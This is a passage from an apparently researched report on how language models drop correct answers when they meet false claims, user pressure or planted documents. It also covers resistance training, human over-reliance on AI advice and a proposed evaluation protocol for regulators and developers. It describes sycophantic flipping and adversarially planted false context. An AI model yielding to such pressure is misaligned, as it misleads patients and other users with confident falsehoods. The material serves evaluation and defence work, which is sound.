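The raw rates for challenges imply an odds ratio of only about 1.3. Averaging over very different questions tends to shrink an odds ratio. There may also be a selection effect, because the researchers challenged a model only after it had answered correctly. The verified answer probably helped models answer harder questions correctly, and a false claim could sway them more easily on those questions.

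The benefit varied between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the verified answer cut the rate in first questions from 1.60% to 0.02%. But Qwen2.5-72B gave in to 9.17% of challenges with the verified answer and 9.78% without it, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B still gave in to 11.96% with it. Both models had the right answer in their instructions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those failures. A live system would probably do worse, because it first has to find the relevant document, and that document could be wrong.

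### Clearing the conversation

Drift lasts only as long as the false statement stays in the context, so an operator could remove the messages that caused it. The evidence that this works in general is weak. In the matched test by Dutta and colleagues, a neutral history reliably helped only Llama 3.2 3B.

Accuracy also depends on what the operator removes from the history. When the researchers deleted the user's pressure but kept the original question and Llama's correct first answer, Llama got only 23 of 46 answers right, compared with 42 with the neutral history. This is surprising because the history contained the correct answer, but Llama may have disregarded that answer because the final request told it to disregard prior claims.

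Failing to return to the right answer isn't always dangerous, because a model may abstain or hedge instead of repeating the falsehood. In an earlier run with five models, Dutta and colleagues continued 126 conversations with the full history in place. The models answered correctly in 68, repeated the falsehood in 20, abstained or hedged in 36 and gave some other answer in 2.

Clearing the history can also delete true information, such as an allergy the patient mentioned earlier. An operator who clears it only after drift occurs needs a way to detect the drift.

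### Answering before reading the context

Comparing a model's answers with and without the context could expose some implausible claims. In the models Mo and colleagues tested, answers were more likely to express doubt about an absurd treatment when the altered trial reports were left out. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, adding the reports concentrated the probability on one answer and almost eliminated "uncertain" before the model generated any text.

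The two answers should come from separate conversations. Answering first does not protect a model by itself, because the models Ping and colleagues tested switched to a wrong answer more often after stating the right one.

When the two answers conflict, the operator, like Pham Van and Tran's system, still needs an estimate of how often the context is right.

### Measuring both kinds of change

A model that never changes its answers has a flip rate of zero, so a test that measures only flips would rank it first. The same model would keep giving a wrong dose after a pharmacist corrected it. This is the main objection to making models more resistant, so a test should also measure correction acceptance, the share of a model's wrong answers that it changes to right ones after a true correction.

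Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both with a test called DuET-PD. They took 1,300 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and 946 from SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions in which the safe option is the correct one. They used half of the questions for testing and the rest for training.

If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user argued for a wrong option over three turns. If the first answer was wrong, the user argued for the right option. In both cases, the user's messages named an option as correct, and most added support such as a logical argument, an expert endorsement or an emotional appeal. The table shows results for five of the nine models, averaged over seven styles of persuasion.

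| Model | Flip rate, knowledge | Corrections accepted, knowledge | Flip rate, safety | Corrections accepted, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 24.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8% | 85.0% | 44.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 97.6% | 75.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Mean of all nine | 79.3% | 93.2% | 52.2% | 54.2% |

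On knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost every correction but also almost every falsehood, with a gap of only 2 points between the two rates. GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections but was much better at telling them from falsehoods, with a gap of 34 points. Some of that gap may not reflect good judgment, because models are probably less certain of their wrong answers and so give them up more easily.

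The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's accuracy after misleading persuasion as 27.32%. This seems worse than the flip rate of 51.1% because it also counts the questions that GPT-4o got wrong at the start. GPT-4o kept about 49% of its initially correct answers.

Tan and colleagues suggest that more capable models resist correction more because they rely more on stored knowledge. The evidence for this is weak. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted about the same share of corrections as Qwen2-7B, a far weaker model. GPT-4o did reject most corrections on safety questions, but that result is based on only about 70 wrong answers. All nine models tested are also old now.

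For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, citing evidence instead of merely repeating the answer raised the average flip rate under false claims by 8.7 points and acceptance of true corrections by 7.7 points. Because these increases were similar, citing evidence made the models easier to persuade but not much better at telling true claims from false ones.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants on both correct and incorrect suggestions, using 600 multiple-choice items built from 272 basic questions. Sinha concluded that a model can change its answers readily without being selective about which suggestions it accepts.

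A single score that combines changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right can be misleading. According to Celebi and colleagues, the SycEval benchmark found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of these were changes from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval for counting valid corrections as sycophancy, although it notes that SycEval also reports the two directions separately. The criticism seems fair, since a safeguard could lower the combined score by stopping a model from correcting its mistakes.

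### Training for resistance

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist false claims. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights to make a preferred reply more likely than an alternative. GPT-4o-mini wrote preferred replies to the simulated user's messages. One version rewarded the model only for giving correct first answers and resisting falsehoods. A balanced version also rewarded it for accepting true corrections.

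They compared both versions with the original model, alone and with a prompt to accept correct information and resist information that might be incorrect.

| Safeguard | Flip rate, knowledge | Corrections accepted, knowledge | Flip rate, safety | Corrections accepted, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resistance-only training | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
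| Balanced training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Resistance-only training nearly eliminated flips on safety questions, but it also left the model accepting almost no corrections. On the same questions, the model with balanced training did much better, accepting 70.3% of corrections with a flip rate of 14.0%. On knowledge questions, however, it still adopted almost three-quarters of the falsehoods.

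A likely reason is that a model can often answer a safety question by looking for the safest option. The trained models were better at this even before anyone tried to persuade them. Their clean accuracy rose from 72.0% to about 90% on safety questions but hardly changed on knowledge questions. Training a model to judge claims about things it doesn't know is harder than training it to defend what it knows, so the good safety results may not carry over to questions about drug doses or filing deadlines. Those results also rest on few cases, because the trained models had only about 50 wrong safety answers to correct.

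Lee tried to make a model more resistant to challenges without retraining it, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it ran. With this change, Qwen3-4B changed none of its right answers when challenged, down from 6.1%. But it also corrected only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%, and its overall accuracy didn't improve.

Lee then applied the pattern only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9. The main obstacle was therefore telling when the model was right, which is also hard to do with confidence scores.

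Letting the model write more before its final answer was more promising. Lee challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how long they could write before answering again. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

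The user's challenge contained no alternative answer or evidence, so the model had to find its own mistake rather than accept a true correction. Lee also tested only small models of up to 8 billion parameters. A specific false claim might be harder to resist than a bare challenge, and more reasoning had mixed effects on flip rates in MedMisBench. Still, a test that allows only short replies could underestimate how often a model corrects itself.

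### When the stubborn model is better

Suppose an operator has to choose between two hypothetical models. Model A flips on 10% of false claims and accepts 40% of true corrections, while Model B flips on 30% and accepts 90%. Both have a clean accuracy of 80%, so each answers 200 of 1,000 questions incorrectly.

Users then challenge 100 of the 1,000 answers. When the answer is right, the challenge is a false claim. When the answer is wrong, the challenge is a true correction. If half of the challenges are false, the totals are:

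Model A: 200 + (0.10 × 50) − (0.40 × 50) = 185 errors

Model B: 200 + (0.30 × 50) − (0.90 × 50) = 170 errors

Model B is better in this case, but the result reverses when most challenges are false.

| False claims among the 100 challenges | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 170 | 134 |
| 50 | 185 | 170 |
| 80 | 200 | 206 |
| 90 | 205 | 218 |

To find the turning point, let k be each model's flip rate and c its correction acceptance. Model A makes fewer errors when the share of false claims among all challenges is above

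(c_B − c_A) / [(c_B − c_A) + (k_B − k_A)] = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) ≈ 71%

Clean accuracy changes the totals but not this threshold, though it does affect the share of challenges that are likely to be false. If users challenge answers at random because they can't tell which are right, about 80% of their challenges will be false, and model A will do better. At a clean accuracy of 95%, about 95% will be false. Resistance therefore becomes more valuable as models improve, unless the people who challenge them can usually spot a mistake. Model B would be better for a hospital pharmacist who objects only with good reason.

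Lee's related rule is that challenging every answer helps a single model if its clean accuracy is below c / (c + k). The limit for model A is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%, so challenges leave its accuracy unchanged. The limit for model B is 0.90 / 1.20, or 75%, so challenges make its accuracy worse. In Lee's own tests, OLMo-2 7B had a clean accuracy of 76.6% on a set of science questions and a limit of 74.2%. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points after the challenge, though the margin of error includes a small gain.

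The same threshold formula can compare the two trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On safety questions, the resistance-only version would make fewer errors after a challenge only if more than about 84% of challenges were false. On knowledge questions, the threshold is lower, about 53%, because the balanced version still adopts many falsehoods.

These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. If adopting a falsehood were twice as bad as refusing a correction, the threshold for preferring model A would fall from 71% to about 56%. That weighting might suit a public health chatbot. A user who offers a true correction already has the right answer, whereas a user with a false belief may act on it once the model agrees. But if the correction is in a document that nobody has read, refusing it could do as much harm as adopting a falsehood.

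## Human review and the decision to deploy

Some wrong answers get past every other safeguard, and then only the reader can catch them. In the 1,000-question example, 30 errors passed the confidence threshold without false statements and 66 with them. If readers catch a third of these errors, 20 remain in the first case and 44 in the second.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

A third is a fair guess for one group of specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They could then change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages from them. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

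Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also show what happened in each combination of right and wrong answers.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of those, or 34%. In all 31, the physician already had the right answer before seeing CORA's.

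The physicians added errors to CORA's output as well as removing some. In 67 cases they were wrong where CORA was right, so they finished with 128 wrong answers to CORA's 92. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

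Citations made CORA's errors more persuasive. Physicians who began with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages CORA cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

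*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they were planted, the average drop on those cases was about 28 points.

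Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

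Some published rates look much lower because they are calculated over all decisions, including those in which the AI's advice was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did so in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, although they gave in to more than a third of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer.

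### Lay readers and lawyers

People without expertise seem to catch fewer errors. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, with hidden instructions that made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Accuracy was about 46% without the assistant, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed right advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. Across all the experiments, participants overruled 19.7% of the faulty answers, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

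A reader who doubts an answer can also decline to act on it, but AI advice makes people less likely to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The model nearly always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI said they didn't know 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

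Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten for a wrong one made them ask the AI less often. It also raised the share of right answers among those with AI to 17%, still below the 33% among people with the same incentive and no AI. Ten cents matters much less than a patient's health, and people have little reason to expect a model to fail at film trivia. Even so, the result is discouraging for any plan that relies on high stakes to make users careful.

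Readers are better at spotting wrong answers on subjects they know something about. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common complaints such as heartburn and chest pain. Depending on the reply, between 11% and 36% judged inaccurate advice to be accurate. The two researchers decided what was accurate, and no clinician checked their labels. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) chose questions that most people get wrong, and its participants agreed with 78.2% of the model's incorrect answers when the model gave no sources or explanation. The share of errors that readers miss therefore depends on the question as much as on the reader, and high-stakes questions are often ones the reader can't answer alone.

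The evidence on lawyers is thinner. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody can yet say how far to rely on legal AI because there is no body of evidence on the question. A survey of 380 Indian law students, in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), found that those who had encountered several fabricated citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. The paper suggests that students learn to check after being caught out by fabrications. It could also be that students who check more find more fabrications.

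### What displayed confidence does to readers

If a confidence score can't stop a wrong answer, an operator might show the score to readers and let them judge. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with yes-or-no reasoning questions in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. People answered, saw a model's answer with or without its stated confidence, and could then revise. Seeing the answer alone improved their accuracy but raised their overconfidence by 4.2 percentage points, from about 4. Seeing both the answer and the model's confidence raised overconfidence by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy. The effect was larger among people who had been unsure at the start, whose overconfidence rose by 14.1 points when they saw both.

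A chatbot's confident tone may matter less than a numerical confidence score. Denecke and Gabarron's participants thought the chatbot sounded confident whether its wording was firm or tentative, and tone made little difference to whether they would follow its advice. This is weak evidence, because the replies also differed in other ways. How uncertainty is displayed also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens increased readers' agreement with the model, and it left them surer of their own answers than marking it on relations did.

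Physicians did better when they saw a confidence signal from other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a score averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped, but the traffic light plausibly did better than the display in Sun and colleagues' experiment because it didn't depend on the confidence of the model that had made the mistake. To protect against drift, the three models would have to judge the case without seeing the false statement, because if they read the same corrupted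 note, all three might be confident in the wrong answer.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that general warnings about the risks lowered people's trust in models for health information but hardly changed how confident they felt about when to use one. Lower trust would make people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### When the reader believes the same falsehood

In most of these studies, the reader first encountered the error in the model's answer. In knowledge drift, the reader may have typed the false statement or read the same document as the model, in which case the wrong answer looks like confirmation.

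Sun and colleagues found that people and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their confidence levels. This is part of why advice helps, since an unsure person usually gets an answer of average quality. They calculate that advice would help unsure people less if the two kinds of uncertainty were more closely related. A false document shared by the person and the model relates them directly. It might lead to the same outcome as the 44 cases in which CORA and the physician were both wrong and nobody recovered, although those errors didn't come from a shared document.

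Citations would probably make this worse. CORA's wrong answers had passages that only appeared to support them, so a careful reader could in principle notice that they didn't. A forged protocol does support the wrong answer, so the reader has to check it against a source that neither the model nor the file contains.

The patient's own theory creates a similar problem. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulate patients who already favor a diagnosis, and note that such input can steer the model. If the model adopts the patient's theory, the patient has no obvious reason to object.

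Suppose that half of the 36 drifted answers that pass the threshold repeat something the reader already believes, and the reader catches none of those. The reader still catches a third of the other 18, or 6. That leaves 30 drifted answers and 20 ordinary errors uncaught, a total of 50 instead of 44.

### From exposure to harm

The example can be turned into a general estimate of how many extra errors false statements cause. For N questions, let e be the share that carry a false statement, a the clean accuracy, f the flip rate, p the share of flipped answers that pass the confidence filter and m the share of those that readers miss. Then

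Extra missed errors = N × e × a × f × p × m = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.67 ≈ 24

This is the difference between 44 and 20, which is 24. To weight the result by harm, an operator multiplies it by the average harm of a missed error, or by the share of missed errors that would be serious. In Zhou and colleagues' clinical review, 45% of the wrong answers were potentially very harmful. At that rate, about 11 of the 24 would be potentially very harmful.

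| Term | Value in the example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (e) | 10% | 16.1% of one collection of drug questions contained a false assumption. For patient records and legal files, any figure is a guess. |
| Clean accuracy (a) | 90% | Many tests measure it, mostly with exam questions. |
| Flip rate (f) | 50% | Measured, but the results run from under 1% to 94%. |
| Passes the filter (p) | 80% | A guess. Studies show scores getting worse at separating right from wrong, not this share. |
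| Missed by readers (m) | 67% | Measured for ordinary or planted errors, at about 66% for Chanda and colleagues' physicians. A guess for drifted answers. |
| Harm | 45% serious | Reviewers' ratings of potential harm. What happens to actual patients is a guess. |

The product of these figures is a rough guide at best. If an operator's estimates of three terms could each be off by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of eight.

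The terms also depend on each other. Suppose half of the false statements come from users and flip 20% of right answers, while the other half come from documents and flip 80%. The average flip rate is still 50%. If readers miss 90% of the user-supplied errors, because they believe them, and 60% of the document-supplied errors, the average for m is 75%. Multiplying the averages gives 27 missed errors in 1,000 questions. Calculating each route separately gives about 24, because the errors readers are worst at catching are the rarer ones. If documents caused both the most flips and the most convincing errors, multiplying the averages would give too low a number instead. It's safer to estimate each route separately and add the results.

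The formula does not account for readers sometimes rejecting correct answers, as the physicians did with CORA's. It also does not account for errors that may occur in clusters, which an average would not show. For example, one false entry in a shared guideline library could mislead everyone who asks about that topic.

### Requiring an expert

One response is to use these systems for high-stakes questions only when an expert checks the answers. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a medical review, calls continuous supervision by physicians essential. In law, *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) warns that overreliance on the technology weakens professional oversight, and it treats lawyers as essential checks.

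The case for human review is strongest where the reader can't recognise an error or undo it. An expert can examine the patient or look up the current statute, and so get information from outside the prompt. A model given a corrupted file doesn't have that information, and neither does a patient who wrote part of the file.

Having an expert available doesn't ensure that the expert will check the model's answers. The physicians in these studies missed many errors even when they gave the test their full attention. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* itself says that judges and lawyers may be especially prone to overreliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, and much of experts' work is hard to verify.

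A trial that gave experts and lay readers the same drifted answers would test this position directly. The requirement would be justified if the experts caught most of them, but it would mainly shift blame to the experts if they caught few more than lay readers did. Evidence that people are harmed while waiting for an expert would also count against the requirement.

### Bounded tasks with controlled inputs

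A second view is that a system may do a defined job if it uses material that someone has checked. Chanda and colleagues come close to this view. They built CORA on a fixed collection of sources and chose an open-weight model so that a clinic could run the model on its own computers and keep the same version. They also want such tools to be judged on cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially when the system is wrong.

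The estimate is the best argument for this view. Because the terms multiply, cutting either exposure from 10% to 1% or the flip rate from 50% to 5% would reduce the 24 extra errors to about 2. But training a model to resist falsehoods, unlike removing them from its sources, can make it reject true corrections.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics of a chatbot with one limited task, preparing patients' referrals to specialists. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do with a referral that contained a serious mistake.

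Operators can control a guideline library much more easily than a patient's account of her symptoms or an old medical record. The most important checks would therefore be an audit of the inputs that are supposed to be controlled and a record of how often staff use the tool for something else. If false statements were nearly as common in those inputs as on the open web, the controls would have achieved little. A low rate of false statements in daily use would be a good reason to extend the approach to other tasks.

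### Comparing with what people do now

The third view is that no adviser is perfect, and that a system should be used if people do better with it than without it. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational when the advice is good. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with little scrutiny. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes them as writing that it is likewise "not inherently irrational". Neither paper argues that this justifies deployment for high-stakes questions.

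For people with medical training, the comparison favours the systems. CORA's users changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model named the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

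The argument is stronger when users are misinformed. Suppose 100 people each ask a question that contains something false they believe. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% and a flip rate of 50% would still give 45 of them the right answer. If all 100 would otherwise have kept their false beliefs, the model does some good, though the other 55 may come away more certain of a mistake. But if all 100 could have asked a pharmacist who would have corrected 90 of them, the model has made things worse.

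In the best comparison with what the public would otherwise do, using a language model did not help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios at home. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, any source they would normally choose, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, significantly less often than the control group, and were no better than that group at deciding what to do next. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information.

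Newer models have replaced all three, and a current one might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic tests with real users before any public deployment in healthcare. To settle the question for drift, such a test would need participants who start with a false belief or a misleading document. Some would use a current model and others their usual sources. This third position would be much stronger if the model's users ended up right more often and no more confident in their remaining errors. It would be hard to defend if they finished with the same false belief and had stopped looking for help.

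## What an evaluation should measure

The estimate of extra missed errors relies on several guesses, and a good evaluation would replace as many as possible with measurements. Some official texts already call for accuracy and robustness, but developers can largely choose how to demonstrate them.

### What official texts require

The most important binding law is the European Union's AI Act, and Article 15 of the act covers the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the wording as it stood in April 2026. Three of its duties are relevant to knowledge drift:

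- Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind that figure, in the instructions for use.
- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, particularly those that come from its interaction with people or other systems.
- The system must also withstand outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs that someone designed to make the model err.

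A patient's honest mistake seems to fall under the second duty and a planted document under the third. But Article 15 doesn't mention testing with false context and sets no maximum flip rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance summary by a German research institute, lists recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". False context would fit that description, but so would misspelled questions, which are a much easier test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

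The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these guidelines would be a natural place to specify a false-context test.

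Some systems will not have to comply even after those dates. A high-risk system that was already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception, and they have until 2 August 2030. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about drug doses may not count as high-risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its volume on generative AI, warns about "confabulation", which it defines as confidently stated but false content. For instance, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The definition also includes output that diverges from the prompt. These two parts conflict in the Hitchcock example, because "Hitchcock" is false and "Kubrick" diverges from the prompt.

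NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment as a draft until 31 March 2026, acknowledges that consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing, the interpretation of results and advice on how evaluators should build their own tests. It therefore gives little help in finding out how a model handles planted falsehoods.

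Developers of medical products also have to consider the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in medical devices, and the World Health Organization has issued guidance on AI in health. A general duty in either to validate a product or monitor its use would not amount to a false-context test, in which testers add false information to questions that the product can otherwise answer.

The same standard applies to system cards, the reports that leading laboratories publish with new models. Hallucination tests can be run without showing the model a false statement, so their scores don't measure flip rate. A sycophancy score comes closer, but it may cover only users' claims, and in MedMisBench, claims from authorities misled models far more than claims from patients. To support a claim about drift, a system card would need to report results for the same questions with and without false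 context, and state the source of that context.

### A test protocol

The table sets out a fuller test. Article 15 doesn't specify any of these items. Some come from methods researchers already use or recommend, and others are inferences from the evidence.

| What to test or report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions with and without a false statement | Separates drift from ignorance | Method of Zhou and colleagues |
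| Flip rate and targeted flip rate | Separates adoption of the falsehood from general disturbance | Method of Zhou and colleagues |
| Repeats with nothing added, and with an unrelated sentence | Shows how often answers change anyway | Inferred from the 2024 Munich experiment |
| Different sources and timings | One average can hide very different rates | Recommended by Ping and colleagues |
| Repeated false statements | Copies can do more damage than one statement | Inferred from the 2024 Munich experiment |
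| Several wordings | One script can give an unusual result | Method of Dutta and colleagues |
| Recovery after a flip | Some models keep the falsehood and others drop it | Method of Dutta and colleagues |
| Confidence on flipped answers | Shows how many would pass the product's filter | Inferred |
| Correction acceptance | Exposes models that resist everything | Method of Tan and colleagues, and of Dutta and colleagues |
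| Expert grading of harm | Flips differ in how much damage they could do | Method of Zhou and colleagues |
| The whole product, with its search and prompts | A model's results may not carry over to the product | Inferred, with a method from Shah and Ozgur |
| A repeat after each update | Old results may no longer hold | Inferred |

### Choosing questions and false statements

The questions should resemble the ones the product will receive, and each needs a verified answer. The wrong answers need checking too, because if one is defensible, the test will count a reasonable change of answer as a flip. Dutta and colleagues had language models write parts of their test, such as the rewordings and wrong answers. When they themselves checked 690 of the items, only 457 passed.

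The false statements in these tests are artificial. A language model wrote all those in MedMisBench, and real errors in medical records may look different. Zhou and colleagues partly address this concern in two ways. Their clinical panel found the added context plausible in 80.9% of the items it reviewed. They also had a different model, GPT-5.4, write new statements for 600 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate hardly changed (63.0%, compared with 63.8% for the originals).

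The second result shows that the flip rate doesn't depend on one model's writing style, but it could still depend on something all machine-written falsehoods share. A developer could reduce this risk by including falsehoods that have already misled someone, such as a diagnosis copied forward in error, a repealed statute or a common misconception about a drug. For a hospital product, incident reports would be a good source.

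Another objection is that public tests leak into training data. Anyone can download MedMisBench, so a developer could train a model on its questions, deliberately or not. The model's flip rate might then fall because it had learned to reject those particular false statements, even if it had not gotten better at rejecting new ones.

Testers can keep some questions private, or write new false statements for each round. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that new statements can be about as effective as the old ones. Testing both sets would also be informative, because a model that resists the old statements much better than the new ones was probably trained on them.

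Invented worlds like Shah and Ozgur's also avoid leakage, but they can't be used to measure a flip rate because the model has no stored answer to change.

NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes it as more rigorous than conventional public benchmarks. For now it covers only image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). The same arrangement could be used to test how models respond to false context. An independent body would hold the questions and the false statements, and developers would see only their scores.

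### Varying the false statement

Ping and colleagues recommend reporting results for each conversational condition instead of one overall rate. Few operators would have the resources to test all 48 of the study's conditions for every update, but a smaller test could cover the combinations that matter most for their product. An assistant that reads hospital protocols mainly needs tests with false documents, while a public health chatbot also needs tests in which users state false beliefs, both in their first question and when they later challenge an answer.

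An evaluation should measure the effect of wording separately, because small changes can have large effects. Dutta and colleagues tested 12 phrasings of a challenge on Qwen 3.5 4B, and the rate at which the model adopted the false answer ranged from 22.2 percentage points below the rate for their standard phrasing to 8.3 points above it. A developer who tried all 12 and published only the lowest rate could make the model look much safer than it is.

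Two researchers independently wrote the 12 phrasings and finalized them before seeing any responses, which is good practice for any test of this kind. The report should give both the average and the worst result across phrasings, since an attacker can keep trying until one works.

### What to record after a flip

The test should continue after the first wrong answer to measure whether the model recovers. Testers can do this by continuing saved copies of the conversation, as Dutta and colleagues did. They might repeat the question in one copy and supply a true correction in another. They should record abstentions separately, because expressing uncertainty is much less dangerous than repeating the falsehood.

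The test should also record the confidence score for each flipped answer, using the same signal the product uses. If the product withholds answers below 80%, the important figure is the share of flipped answers at or above 80%. This share was one of the guessed terms in the estimate of missed errors, and collecting it takes almost no extra work once the test is running.

Another experiment by Dutta and colleagues shows what a test can miss if it doesn't measure correction acceptance. Whenever a model changed its answer, their policy asked the same model the original question and a reworded version, each in a new conversation. If the two answers agreed, the policy returned that answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

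Across two small models, starting new conversations reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 true corrections, right answers fell from 163 to none because the new conversations no longer contained the evidence for the corrections. Testing only false claims would have shown the small improvement but missed this loss.

### Harm, and the product as a whole

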